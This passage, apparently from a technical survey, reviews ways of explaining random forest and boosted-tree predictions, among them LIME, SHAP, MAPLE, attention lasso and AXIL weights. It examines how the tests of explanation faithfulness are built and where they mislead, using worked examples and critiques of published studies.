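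The bandwidths are also informative, and computing them requires only the forest's weights and the training inputs, not the second half's labels. In the simulation, the kernel was typically narrow along the two relevant features and wide along the other three, because a forest seldom needs to separate examples by a feature that doesn't affect the label. A narrow bandwidth therefore suggests that the forest splits on that feature near the query. However, if a feature the forest doesn't use is strongly correlated with one it does, the neighbours will be close in both, so the bandwidth will be narrow along both. The bandwidth can also be wide along a feature with a large effect if the trees leave strong linear effects to the final line, as in *Local Linear Forests*.

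Verdinelli and Wasserman also applied the method to Covid-19 deaths in US counties in early December 2020. The forest predicted the logarithm of average daily deaths from seven measures, each averaged over the previous two months, put on a log scale and then standardised. The table gives the local slopes for two of the measures, with standard errors in brackets.

| County | Share of people staying home | Previous deaths |
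|---|---|---|
| New York, NY | 0.148 (0.056) | 0.128 (0.082) |
| Elkhart, IN | 0.204 (0.159) | 0.141 (0.087) |
| DuPage, IL | −0.006 (0.089) | 0.211 (0.069) |
| Lubbock, TX | 0.105 (0.108) | 0.107 (0.074) |

In New York, a rise of one standard deviation in the staying-home measure goes with about 16% more deaths, since e^0.148 is 1.16. Verdinelli and Wasserman stress that the analysis is predictive and not causal, so this does not show that staying home caused deaths. People may have stayed home more where the epidemic was worse.

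Most of the slopes are too uncertain to explain much about a single county. Of the 28 slopes for these four counties, only three are more than twice their standard error. Two of these, for staying home in New York and previous deaths in DuPage, are in the table. The third, for Covid-like symptoms in DuPage, is printed as 0.62, which is probably a misprint for 0.062. The printed value is almost three times as large as any other slope and is the only one with two decimal places instead of three. Across all counties, narrow bandwidths and large slopes both pointed to staying home and previous deaths as the most important measures. This pattern is more convincing than any one county's list.

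### Making the local line the model

If people act on the local line's prediction instead of the forest's, the gap between the slopes and the forest no longer matters, because the slopes are part of the calculation behind the decision.

Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, take this approach with a method called attention lasso. For each query, it measures similarity by Breiman's proximity, the share of trees in which two examples share a leaf. It converts these shares into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. It then fits a weighted lasso to the training labels and blends the result with a single lasso fitted to the whole data set, in proportions chosen by cross-validation. Each query gets its own short list of coefficients, and grouping similar lists shows how the effects of features differ across the data.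 For 228 prostate cancer patients, for example, the coefficient for brain metastasis varied a good deal between patients, while the one for the gene PTEN was fairly constant.

The formula still gives substantial weight to examples unlike the query. Proximities lie between 0 and 1, so an example that shares every leaf with the query gets at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of one that shares none. LIME's default weights vary by a similar factor. Craig and colleagues mention an optional setting that increases the differences between weights, which would be needed for the coefficients to describe a small neighbourhood.

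In tests on 12 regression data sets from UCI, attention lasso had a lower squared error than the ordinary lasso on 11 and a lower error than local linear forests on seven. An ordinary forest did better than attention lasso on four. On data about concrete strength, for example, the forest's squared error was 64.3% below the lasso's and attention lasso's was 62.8% below, so the readable model was almost as accurate as the forest. The gap was larger on property valuations, where the forest's error was 29.5% below the lasso's and attention lasso's was 18.2% below.

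*Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability* (2025) also builds the slopes into the model. It adapts the forest algorithm to estimate a linear model whose coefficients vary from case to case, and proves convergence rates for the estimates.

Craig and colleagues analyze a simplified version of their method that uses a single tree. They prove that, as the data grow, the local lasso selects exactly the features that affect the outcome near the query and gets the direction of each effect right, with probability approaching one. This doesn't contradict Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which assumes no knowledge of how the data arose, because Craig and colleagues' proof requires independent features and a true function that is continuous, piecewise linear and dependent on the same features in every piece. These assumptions rule out correlated features, such as income and debt ratio, and outcomes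 that jump at a threshold, as the labels in the one-split example do.

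## Which explanations hold up when tested against the model?

In Plumb and colleagues' own tests, MAPLE mostly did better than LIME. Other researchers have since compared LIME, SHAP and various surrogates on many more models, including forests. The results depend heavily on the criteria each study used to judge the explanations. For example, LIME did slightly better than SHAP in one study and much worse in another.

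### Agreement at the explained input

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023) tested four methods, including their own, BELLA, on forests of 100 trees. BELLA fits a line to real cases around the query and picks the neighbourhood size that gives the most dependable fit. They held out a tenth of each of 12 regression data sets and measured how far each explanation's value at the explained input was from the forest's prediction. The table shows the typical gap (root mean squared error) for six of the data sets, and the average number of features in the explanations.

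| Data set | LIME | BELLA | MAPLE | SHAP | Features: LIME and BELLA | Features: MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 1.57 | 1.52 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Bike rentals | 338.5 | 228.1 | 61.2 | 0.00 | 7.9 | 13.4 |
| Concrete | 5.78 | 5.11 | 2.22 | 0.00 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Superconductors | 30.68 | 15.52 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 12.6 | 81.0 |
| White wine | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
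| Real estate | 5.19 | 5.04 | 2.55 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

MAPLE's error was lower than LIME's on all 12 data sets, probably in part because its explanations included more features. LIME's user has to set the number of features, and Radulovic and colleagues used the number that BELLA had chosen. On superconductors, MAPLE used all 81 features and LIME about 13. But on real estate, LIME used four of the five features and its error was still twice MAPLE's, so the choice of neighbourhood seems to matter too.

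SHAP's errors of zero follow entirely from its definition, because the scores and the baseline always sum to the prediction. Radulovic and colleagues instead attribute them to explanations that are exact but apply to a single case. Suppose a forest predicts 17, the baseline is 22 and there are two features. Scores of −5 and 0 give an error of zero, but so do 0 and −5, or 95 and −100. The test therefore can't detect whether SHAP divided the difference correctly between the features.

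*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) warns about a less obvious version of this mistake. To test SHAP on a new input, an analyst might take the nearest cases that already have explanations, add up each case's scores, average the sums and add the baseline. But each sum equals that case's prediction minus the baseline, so the result is the average of the model's predictions for the neighbours, and invented scores with the same sums would give the same result.

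Exact forest weights would also have zero error in Radulovic and colleagues' test, again by construction. So would a flat line at the forest's prediction, which gives every feature zero importance. MAPLE's low errors are therefore evidence that its lines pass close to the forest's output at the query, but little evidence that their slopes are right.

### Rebuilding predictions from the scores

Selbæk and Hammer's own test is harder to pass by construction. They explain a few hundred training cases, plot each feature's scores against its values, and average the scores in up to 20 bins to get one curve per feature. To predict the model's output for a new case, they read each curve at the case's value for that feature and add up the results. They compare these sums with the model's outputs on held-out data. They ran the test on 13 real data sets, with 20 random splits of each, using four kinds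 of model, including a random forest.

The table gives the average R² across the four kinds of model. For the last column, Selbæk and Hammer fitted one multiplier per feature, which corrects scores that are too large or too small overall. Partial dependence is an older method that sets a feature to a given value in every case and averages the model's outputs.

| Source of the curves | Scores as they are | Scores rescaled |
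|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |
| No explanation (binned predictions) | not reported | 0.781 |

The result of this test does depend on the scores. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416, much worse than always predicting the model's average output.

Rescaling helps LIME a lot because LIME's ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients. But even rescaled LIME scores worse than the control in the last row, which bins the model's own predictions by feature value and uses no explanation. Selbæk and Hammer write in their introduction that this control does worse than every explanation method. Their detailed comparison leaves out LIME, and their figures for LIME contradict the claim.

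SHAP beat the control by a modest margin. For forests alone, R² was 0.857 with SHAP and 0.824 with the control, so on this measure SHAP scores add a little to what we could learn by plotting the forest's predictions against each feature. Interventional and path-dependent TreeSHAP did about equally well on forests (0.857 and 0.859), although the two can rank features differently in a single prediction. The curves average over many cases, so the test can miss errors that cancel out.

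SHAP's lead over partial dependence also depends on the data. SHAP was slightly worse in each of five simulated designs with independent features, by 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence is the best possible sum of one-feature curves when features are independent, so SHAP could not improve on it there. An explanation can't score better under their method by describing interactions, because the method only adds curves together.

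### Surrogates for the whole forest

LIME and MAPLE fit a new surrogate for each prediction, whereas a global surrogate is a single readable model that is meant to approximate the forest for all inputs. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, November 2026) compares 12 global methods on forests of 500 trees, using 11 simulations and 67 real data sets. Some fit a tree or a linear model to the forest's predictions, some extract rules from the forest's trees, and some pick or build one representative tree.

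In regression, SLIM matched the forests most closely, with the lowest error on 23 of the 28 data sets. It builds a small tree with a separate linear model in each leaf. A single linear model was among the best three on 14 of the data sets, so those forests were probably close to linear. In classification, inTrees had the best average rank over 39 data sets. It collects the paths in the forest's trees, simplifies them, and keeps a short list of rules.

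Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether each surrogate used the same features as the forest, and this changed the rankings. In one simulation with 20 features, the outcome depended only on whether the first two differed. RuleFit, which combines rules with linear terms, came closest to the forest's predictions but used a rather different mix of features. The most representative tree, which is one of the forest's own trees, was usually closest in the features it used, but it was often a poor summary of the forest's predictions. In a simulation with eight relevant features and 92 irrelevant ones, it used all 100 and had 671 splits.

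A surrogate can therefore closely match a forest's outputs on real data and still misdescribe how the forest produces them. Such a surrogate counts as faithful if the test is output agreement, but not under Jacovi and Goldberg's stricter definition.

It isn't clear how hard these forests were to imitate. Mairhöfer and colleagues report a minimum node size of 10% of the training data, which would make the trees small and the predictions smooth, but a tree with 671 splits seems inconsistent with that setting.

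### Changing the inputs

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied the input-change test to both LIME and SHAP. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for cases where nobody knows the right output. It checks whether outputs change as they should when the inputs change. For example, if an explanation ranks one feature above another, shifting the first should move the prediction more than shifting the second by the same amount.

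Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. They tested 50 inputs per data set. The 16 models kept for California house prices were all boosted trees. The 27 kept for red wine quality included 16 random forests or a close variant and 11 boosted trees, so only the wine results apply to random forests.

| Result | California: SHAP | California: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
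|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top feature failed to move the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Rank correlation between scores and output changes | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Low-scoring features that still had an effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Ratio of the top two scores was wrong | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The first row is an easy test because it compares only the two ends of the ranking. Random scores would fail it about half the time. Both methods failed it in a fifth to a quarter of cases on wine, which is a poor result for such an easy test. The last row shows that the sizes of the scores are even less reliable than their order. A feature with twice another's score often doesn't have twice the effect.

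LIME did as well as SHAP or better in every row, reversing Selbæk and Hammer's ranking. A likely reason is that Spieker and colleagues move every feature by the same amount, which favours scores that behave like slopes. For the model 3x₁ + x₂, with both features averaging 0 and a query of (1, 5), the SHAP scores are 3 and 5, and both are correct. But one more unit of x₁ raises the output by 3, while one more unit of x₂ raises it by only 1, so this test would record a failure. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method is at fault.

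An audit from August 2026 removed features instead of shifting them. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, predicted levels of malnutrition in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. For 30 test cases they replaced the highest-scoring features with their averages and calculated

fidelity = 1 − |change in output| / |original output|.

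| Model and method | 3 features removed | 10 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.757 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.620 |

By Ralinirina and colleagues' formula, a score near 1 means that the forest's output barely changed when the features ranked as important were removed. Those features therefore made little difference, but Ralinirina and colleagues treat a high score as a good one. The output changed by 14% without SHAP's top three features and by 12.5% without LIME's, which slightly favours SHAP. With 82 of the 83 features removed, the two methods' scores have to be almost the same, because both methods have removed almost the same features.

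The mistake affects the audit's conclusions. Its overall "trust score" averages fidelity with a measure of stability. For a neural network, LIME scores 0.812 and SHAP scores 0.729, but SHAP comes out ahead if we reverse the fidelity scores.

The flat scores for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, are harder to interpret. Removing the three top-ranked features changed its output by 38%, and removing 79 more did not increase the change. That could mean both methods found the few features XGBoost relies on. Ralinirina and colleagues instead attribute the scores to the model's overconfidence, which they think makes the test uninformative. Removing three random features would have helped to settle this, but they report no such control. In some cases TreeSHAP gave every feature a score of zero, so its "top three" were arbitrary, which counts against the first explanation.

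### How often LIME and SHAP disagree

Explanation methods often disagree, though how often depends on the data and the methods. The best-known study is *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compared six methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that this study found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people often treat as interchangeable. But LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they explained an image classifier.

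*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared overall feature rankings from LIME and SHAP for a credit-risk model with 17 features. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, only about two more than random lists of ten would share on average. Random lists would share eight or more about 5% of the time. The two methods ordered 20 of the 28 pairs of shared features the same way. LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owns a home outright, ranked only eleventh for SHAP.

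In the same study, SHAP rankings differed less among the five component models than they did from LIME rankings. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.78 between component models and 0.43 between methods, although the second figure is based on only eight features. A lender could therefore change its stated reasons more by switching explanation method than by switching model.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates these two kinds of disagreement. Models that rely on different features should have different explanations. When two methods explain the same model differently, at least one may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. In the one-split tree, LIME's default score for the query is 0.67 and SHAP's is 0.5. Both are correct, because LIME compares the query's bin with the other three bins, while SHAP compares the query with the four training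 inputs.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that two methods explain the same output at the same level of detail, treat missing features the same way, and use the same baseline before concluding that they contradict each other. It also recommends checking that sampling noise is small. Noise is mainly a problem for LIME, which was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs in Patel's tests.

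Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they're faithful either. LIME almost always ranked the same feature first across the 27 wine models, even though the models came from two families. Spieker and colleagues couldn't tell whether that feature dominated every model or LIME was obscuring differences between them.

### How the tests themselves mislead

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. The audit in Madagascar got the second choice backwards. The first choice causes problems more often, because removing a feature means replacing its value with another.

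In the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ with the query (1, 5), setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 5, so x₂ looks more important. Setting x₂ to 4 instead lowers the output by only 1, which makes x₁ look more important. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that the replacement also affects which explanation methods score best on linear models. Methods that multiply each slope by the feature's value score best when the test replaces features with zero, while methods that report the slope alone score best when it adds random noise. Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the order depended heavily on the replacement, so an analyst could choose a replacement that makes a favoured method win.

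Even a sensible-looking replacement for the query can give an arbitrary result with a forest. The one-split tree's training inputs average 0, which is exactly where the tree splits, and none of them is within one unit of that average. Replacing the query with this average makes the tree output 0 or 1 depending on how the software breaks ties, so the audit's fidelity formula would give either 0 or 1.

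This is also a mild case of an off-distribution input. Replacing 82 of 83 features with averages is much more extreme, because the resulting input describes a place and year that are average in nearly everything, including categories that have no average. Picard and colleagues found that, in images, the replacements that removed the most information also produced the least realistic pictures. A similar trade-off probably holds for tables. If we swap in values from similar records, the inputs stay realistic but the new values still reveal much of what we meant to remove.

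Where a test measures agreement also matters. Radulovic and colleagues measured it at the query, Spieker and colleagues one step away, and Selbæk and Hammer over the whole data set. Burger's surrogates for a neural network matched it well overall but poorly near the query, so they would look good or bad depending on where a study measured agreement.

Selbæk and Hammer tested metrics for judging explanations. They damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling them, then recorded how often their own metric and five established ones rated the original as better. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

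| Metric | What it rewards | Preferred the original, all damage | Preferred the original, shuffled only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores that track output changes when groups of features take average values | 98% | 100% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | Scores that rebuild the model's predictions | 97% | 100% |
| Max-sensitivity | Scores that change little when the input does | 96% | 96% |
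| Infidelity | Scores that predict the effect of small changes | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | Scores concentrated on a few features | 35% | 29% |
| Complexity | Scores concentrated on a few features | 32% | 28% |

Sparseness and complexity usually gave the damaged version a better score. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but a reader who sees them next to faithfulness metrics in a benchmark may assume that a better score means a better explanation. Max-sensitivity did well here because noise makes the explanation's scores unstable. It would still rate an explanation as perfect if it listed the same scores for every input, whatever the model did.

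Infidelity did worse than guessing on shuffled explanations. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the scores. Another possible reason is that infidelity treats each score as a slope. In the one-split tree, the correct SHAP value of 0.5 would then mean that moving the query by 0.1 changes the output by 0.05. The output doesn't change, so a score of zero would do better on infidelity.

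These results depend on the kind of damage. Selbæk and Hammer damaged the curves and then computed the scores from them, which may have helped their own metric. Even so, a metric is flawed if it scores a shuffled explanation above an intact one.

### The four tests on the one-split tree

There seems to be no published test that directly compares exact forest weights with LIME or SHAP on the same forest. Rosaler and colleagues present the weights as a complement to SHAP and use both without scoring one against the other. Tan and colleagues came closest by comparing prototypes with Shapley values, but they tested what people could predict, and their prototypes weren't the forest's weights. None of the 2026 studies described above includes the weights or forest-guided smoothing.

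Different types of explanation are hard to compare, partly because of the metrics. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, found that researchers rarely apply a given metric to more than one or two types of explanation. For example, a test that removes the top-ranked features can't evaluate a list of training examples, because the list doesn't rank features.

We can work out the answers for the one-split tree by hand. The table uses the query 0.5, where the tree predicts 1. A method fails a test if it makes a wrong prediction, and does not address the test if it makes no prediction.

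| Test | Exact forest weights | Forest-guided smoothing | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Passes (1) | Fails (0.68) | Passes with default bins (1); fails with a line (0.69) | Passes (0.5 + 0.5 = 1) |
| Input-change | Does not address | Fails (slope of 0.35 where the tree is flat) | Fails (default bins predict a fall of 0.67 from 0.5 to 1.5; the tree stays at 1) | Fails if read as a slope; passes as an average contrast with the training inputs |
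| Label-change | Passes (0.5 for each label on the right) | Fails (0.48 and 0.20) | Does not address | Does not address |
| Removal | Mixed | Mixed | Does not address | Does not address |

The figures for smoothing use its default width, and the LIME line uses samples with a standard deviation of 1. With a much narrower neighbourhood, the line would match the model's output and correctly predict the effect of small input changes, but not of changes that cross the split.

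The two methods that score individual training examples get mixed results when tested by removing examples, for opposite reasons. The exact weights correctly identify the examples at 1 and 2 but rank them equally, even though removing only the one at 2 changes nothing.

Forest-guided smoothing correctly ranks the example at 1 first, but it ranks the example at −1 second. Without those two examples, the tree still splits at 0 and predicts 1.

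## Does the rewriting work for boosted trees and neural networks?

A random forest has exact weights because its trees average training labels. Each boosted tree instead averages the errors left by earlier trees, so a label affects the final prediction through a series of corrections. Geertsema and Lu prove in the 2026 version of their paper that exact weights still exist if the boosted model minimises squared error. Ordinary neural networks have no exact weights on training labels, but several methods compute approximate ones.

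### Following the labels through boosting

A boosted regression model begins by predicting the average training label for every input. It then adds trees one at a time. Before each tree, the algorithm subtracts the current predictions from the labels to get a residual for each training example. It grows a small tree on the residuals, multiplies the tree's output by a fixed fraction λ, called the learning rate, and adds the result to the predictions.

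With the trees held fixed, as for forests, all of these steps are averages, subtractions and multiplications by a constant. They turn weighted sums of labels into other weighted sums of labels, so we can track the weights along with the predictions. Let kᵢ be the list of weights in the current prediction for example i, and let eⱼ be a list with 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. Example j's residual is its label minus its prediction, so the residual's weights are eⱼ − kⱼ. The next tree averages the residuals in each leaf, which gives

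new kᵢ = old kᵢ + λ × the average of (eⱼ − old kⱼ) over the examples j in i's leaf.

Every list starts with 1/n for each of the n labels. Geertsema and Lu stack the lists into a matrix K and write the same rule as

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + λWₜ(I − Kₜ₋₁),

where I is the identity matrix and Wₜ replaces each row with the average row in its leaf of tree t. They call the final weights AXIL weights (additive explanations with instance loadings). A new query also has exact weights, because each tree sends it to a leaf whose residuals are already weighted sums of labels.

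Suppose four training examples have the labels 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first tree has the leaves {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the second has {1} and {2, 3, 4}. The prediction for example 1 develops as follows:

| Stage | Weight on label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average label | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| After tree 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2.0 |
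| After tree 2 | 0.6875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1.0 |

In the second tree, example 1 is alone in its leaf, so the update halves its old weights and adds 0.5 to the weight on its own label. Labels 3 and 4 would have zero weight in a forest, because those examples never share a leaf with example 1. Here they keep some weight because the model started from the overall average.

The weights in each prediction always sum to one. If every tree trains on the full data set, each label's weights across all the training predictions also sum to one. Adding up a label's weights therefore can't identify the examples that matter most to the model as a whole.

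### Why some weights are negative

Unlike a forest's weights, a boosted model's weights can be negative. With a learning rate of 1 and the same leaves, the first tree's prediction for example 2 is the average of labels 1 and 2. Raising label 1 raises that prediction, which lowers example 2's residual. Example 3 shares a leaf with example 2 in the second tree, so the model's prediction for example 3 falls. The weights for that prediction on labels 1 to 4 are −1/6, 1/6, 1/2 and 1/2.

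Negative weights let boosting predict values outside the range of its training labels. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, and the training examples (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the labels 0, 1 and 1. With a learning rate of 1, one split on each feature gives (1, 1) a prediction of

label at (1, 0) + ½ × label at (0, 1) − ½ × label at (0, 0) = 1.5.

The model has learned that each feature raises the outcome, and it adds the two effects. A forest could predict at most 1. But the explanation of the model's prediction is harder to read, because the example at (0, 0) counts as a contrast with the query rather than as a similar case.

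### Computing one prediction's weights

For a million training examples, the full matrix K would take 8 terabytes. When Geertsema and Lu need the weights for only one prediction, they avoid building K by working backwards from the last tree.

In the four-example case, we start with the list (1, 0, 0, 0) for example 1. Averaging it within the second tree's leaves and multiplying by 0.5 gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0). We record this and subtract it from the list, which leaves (0.5, 0, 0, 0). We repeat the step with the first tree, recording (0.125, 0.125, 0, 0), which leaves (0.375, −0.125, 0, 0). These remaining entries average 0.0625, which is the weight every label gets from the initial prediction. Adding the three parts gives the weights in the table.

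The running time grows with the number of examples times the number of trees. With 100 trees and ten million training examples, the calculation took 121 seconds for ten predictions. It needs only the learning rate and a record of which leaf each example reached. If each tree trains on a random subset of the examples, it also needs a record of which examples each tree used. LightGBM, the boosting software that Geertsema and Lu used, doesn't provide this, so their code requires every tree to use the full training set.

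### The label-change test is a definition

Geertsema and Lu compared AXIL with three earlier methods for boosted trees, using software from Brophy and colleagues:

- BoostIn adds up products of gradients over the course of training. With squared error, this amounts to multiplying the query's residual by the training example's residual whenever the two share a leaf.
- TREX fits a kernel model to the boosted model's predictions and then divides each of the kernel model's predictions among the training examples.
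- LeafInfluence estimates how a training example affects the values in the leaves.

The experiments used boosted models of 100 trees, trained on 20 regression data sets with between 252 and 10,000 examples. The label-change test measured how well each method predicted the effect of raising a training label by one standard deviation. It used 30 randomly chosen labels in each data set and up to 50 queries. AXIL's predicted changes had a correlation of 1.000 with the true changes on every data set. The average correlation was about 0.67 for TREX and about 0.28 for BoostIn.

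Geertsema and Lu acknowledge that they used AXIL's own weights to calculate the true changes, so AXIL's score was guaranteed unless the software had a bug. The other two scores show that neither method can replace exact weights. TREX's correlation ranged from 0.13 on forest-fire data to 0.98 on computer-activity data, so a user couldn't rely on it for a new data set.

BoostIn measures something different, so its low score doesn't make it a bad method. In the four-example case, example 2 has a residual of 0 after the first tree, so BoostIn gives it no credit in the second, although changing its label would change the second tree's output. The sign of a BoostIn score depends on whether the model's prediction for the query is too high or too low, so pooling many queries into one correlation probably lowered its result further.

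### The removal test is evidence

AXIL's weights treat the trees as fixed, but retraining can change them, so AXIL could have done poorly on the removal test. For up to 100 test predictions per data set, Geertsema and Lu ranked the training examples by the absolute value of their scores. They deleted the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2% in turn, retrained each time, and averaged the absolute changes in the prediction. The table gives this average for five data sets, in the units of each label. A higher number means the method found examples whose removal changed the predictions more.

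| Data set | AXIL | BoostIn | TREX | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 13.99 | 7.16 | 9.75 | 1.33 |
| Concrete | 3.84 | 3.27 | 3.39 | 0.85 |
| Diabetes | 22.0 | 22.9 | 18.7 | 10.8 |
| White wine | 0.239 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.102 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.359 | 0.429 | 0.335 | 0.061 |

AXIL had the highest average on 14 of the 20 data sets, but it beat every other method by a statistically significant margin on only five. On another 13, it tied for the top with at least one other method, meaning the test found no significant difference between them. BoostIn clearly beat it on the remaining two. LeafInfluence was too slow for the larger data sets and had the lowest average of the four methods on 11 of the 14 where it ran.

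These results show that fixed-tree weights usually identify examples that matter after retraining, since removing the examples AXIL picked changed predictions about two to ten times as much as removing random ones. They are weaker evidence that AXIL is better than BoostIn or TREX. Each data set had only one split into training and test data, and the significance tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons. The protocol may also have favoured AXIL because it measured changes in the prediction, whereas Brophy and colleagues' original version measured changes in the error on a test case, which suits BoostIn.

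Geertsema and Lu explain AXIL's two losses by saying that no training example in those data sets had much influence. They point to the small absolute changes in the predictions, but the size of these changes depends on the label's units. Their explanation is doubtful for energy efficiency, where deleting BoostIn's top examples moved the predictions seven times as far as deleting random ones.

A more likely reason is that AXIL's ranking ignores the labels. If a leaf has m examples with an average label of ȳ, deleting example i moves the average by

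(ȳ − yᵢ)/(m − 1).

An example with a typical label can therefore have a large weight even if deleting it makes no difference. Multiplying each weight by the gap between the label and the prediction would account for this, but the comparison didn't include such a score.

### Where exact weights stop

The proof for boosting requires the starting prediction, residuals and leaf values to be linear in the labels. A ridge penalty on the leaf values preserves this linearity because it only changes the divisor in each leaf. A lasso-style penalty breaks it by setting small leaf values to exactly zero. Absolute-error and quantile losses also break it, because each new tree then depends on the signs of the residuals, not their sizes.

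Boosted classifiers usually minimise log-loss and start from the log-odds of the average label, log(ȳ/(1 − ȳ)). With four labels of 0 or 1, this is −1.10 if one label is 1, and 1.10 if three are. If this starting value were a weighted sum of the labels with fixed weights, the weights would have to be equal, because the value doesn't depend on which labels are 1. But each weight would have to be −1.10 to give the right value when one label is 1, and 0.37 when three are. Later trees could make the model linear in the labels only by cancelling this nonlinearity exactly.

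Neural networks fail for a different reason. A network passes its inputs through layers of adjustable parameters, and training changes the parameters in several layers at once. Take a tiny network whose output is b × max(0, ax). Both parameters start at 1, and there is one training example, with input 1 and label y. One step of training on squared error with a learning rate of 0.1 changes both a and b to 0.9 + 0.1y, so the output at 1 becomes

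(0.9 + 0.1y)².

Raising the label from 1 to 2 raises the output by 0.21, and raising it from 2 to 3 raises the output by 0.23, so no fixed weight on the label can produce both increases.

Geertsema and Lu prove that this happens in a broad class of networks trained on squared error, unless later steps happen to cancel the effect. The main exception is a network whose earlier layers stay fixed while a linear method, such as ridge regression, fits the last one. Its predictions are exactly linear in the labels.

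### Derivatives as a substitute

If no fixed weight exists, we can still compute how fast the prediction changes as a label changes. Geertsema and Lu collect these rates in a matrix, which we call the label-response Jacobian. In the tiny network, the rate at y = 2 is 0.22, so raising the label to 3 should raise the output by about 0.22. The actual rise is 0.23. Raising the label to 12 should raise the output by about 2.2, but the actual rise is 3.2.

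For a model whose parameters minimise a smooth loss, the Jacobian is

J = −G × H⁻¹ × C.

Here C describes how changing the labels shifts the slope of the loss, H⁻¹ converts that shift into the parameters' movement to the new minimum, and G converts that movement into changes in predictions. The formula requires H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, to be positive definite at the minimum. A network that stops training early, like the tiny one above, hasn't reached a minimum, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Geertsema and Lu leave open how accurate the approximation is for real networks.

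For boosted trees with fixed structure, the Jacobian is the matrix of AXIL weights. This usually still holds if the algorithm regrows the trees with the same random draws, provided the change in the label is small enough. A split changes only when another candidate scores better, so a tiny change in the label leaves every split in place unless two candidates are exactly tied. Larger changes can make the prediction jump, and the derivative doesn't capture these jumps.

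Influence functions use the same H⁻¹ but estimate the effect of giving a training example slightly more weight in the loss. If a model predicts the average of n labels, the derivative of its prediction with respect to each label is 1/n. But giving extra weight to an example whose label equals the average doesn't change the prediction, so that example's influence is zero. Influence functions are therefore closer to the removal test, and the Jacobian is closer to the label-change test.

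Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, approximate a network by following its training. A trained network's prediction equals its prediction before training plus the change at every step. They replace each change with a linear approximation based on the network's gradients at that moment. With squared error, each approximate change is linear in the residuals, so adding them up gives

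prediction ≈ weighted sum of labels + a term from the untrained network.

In the tiny network this is 0.2y + 0.8, which gives 1.20 at y = 2, while the true output is 1.21. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 reduces the error from that one step to 0.0001. The method treats the gradients as fixed, much as AXIL treats the splits as fixed, so its weights leave out how a different label would have changed the later steps.

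Jeffares and colleagues tested the rewriting on a network trained on 1,000 images to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. At small learning rates, the rewriting had a negligible error, orders of magnitude lower than that of a single linear approximation around the network's initial weights. But the method needs the gradients for every training and test example at every step, which they say probably takes too much computation for very large networks.

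Jeffares and colleagues also point out that this approximation has the same form as a boosted model. Both add up corrections based on the residuals of training examples and differ only in how they measure similarity. A tree's similarities are never negative and sum to one, while a network's have no limit and can become extreme for unusual inputs. On housing data, the network's errors and similarity values both grew faster than the boosted trees' as the test set contained more unusual cases. They used their weights to study model complexity and didn't test them as explanations of individual predictions.

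### Economic forecasts as historical analogies

In economic forecasting, each training example is a quarter that the reader may remember, whereas training examples elsewhere are often anonymous records. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2024) uses those quarters to explain forecasts of US inflation, growth and unemployment. The data contain many overlapping indicators, which makes feature scores hard to use. In a talk of the same title at the European Central Bank, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) counted 1,732 predictors and only 252 quarters.

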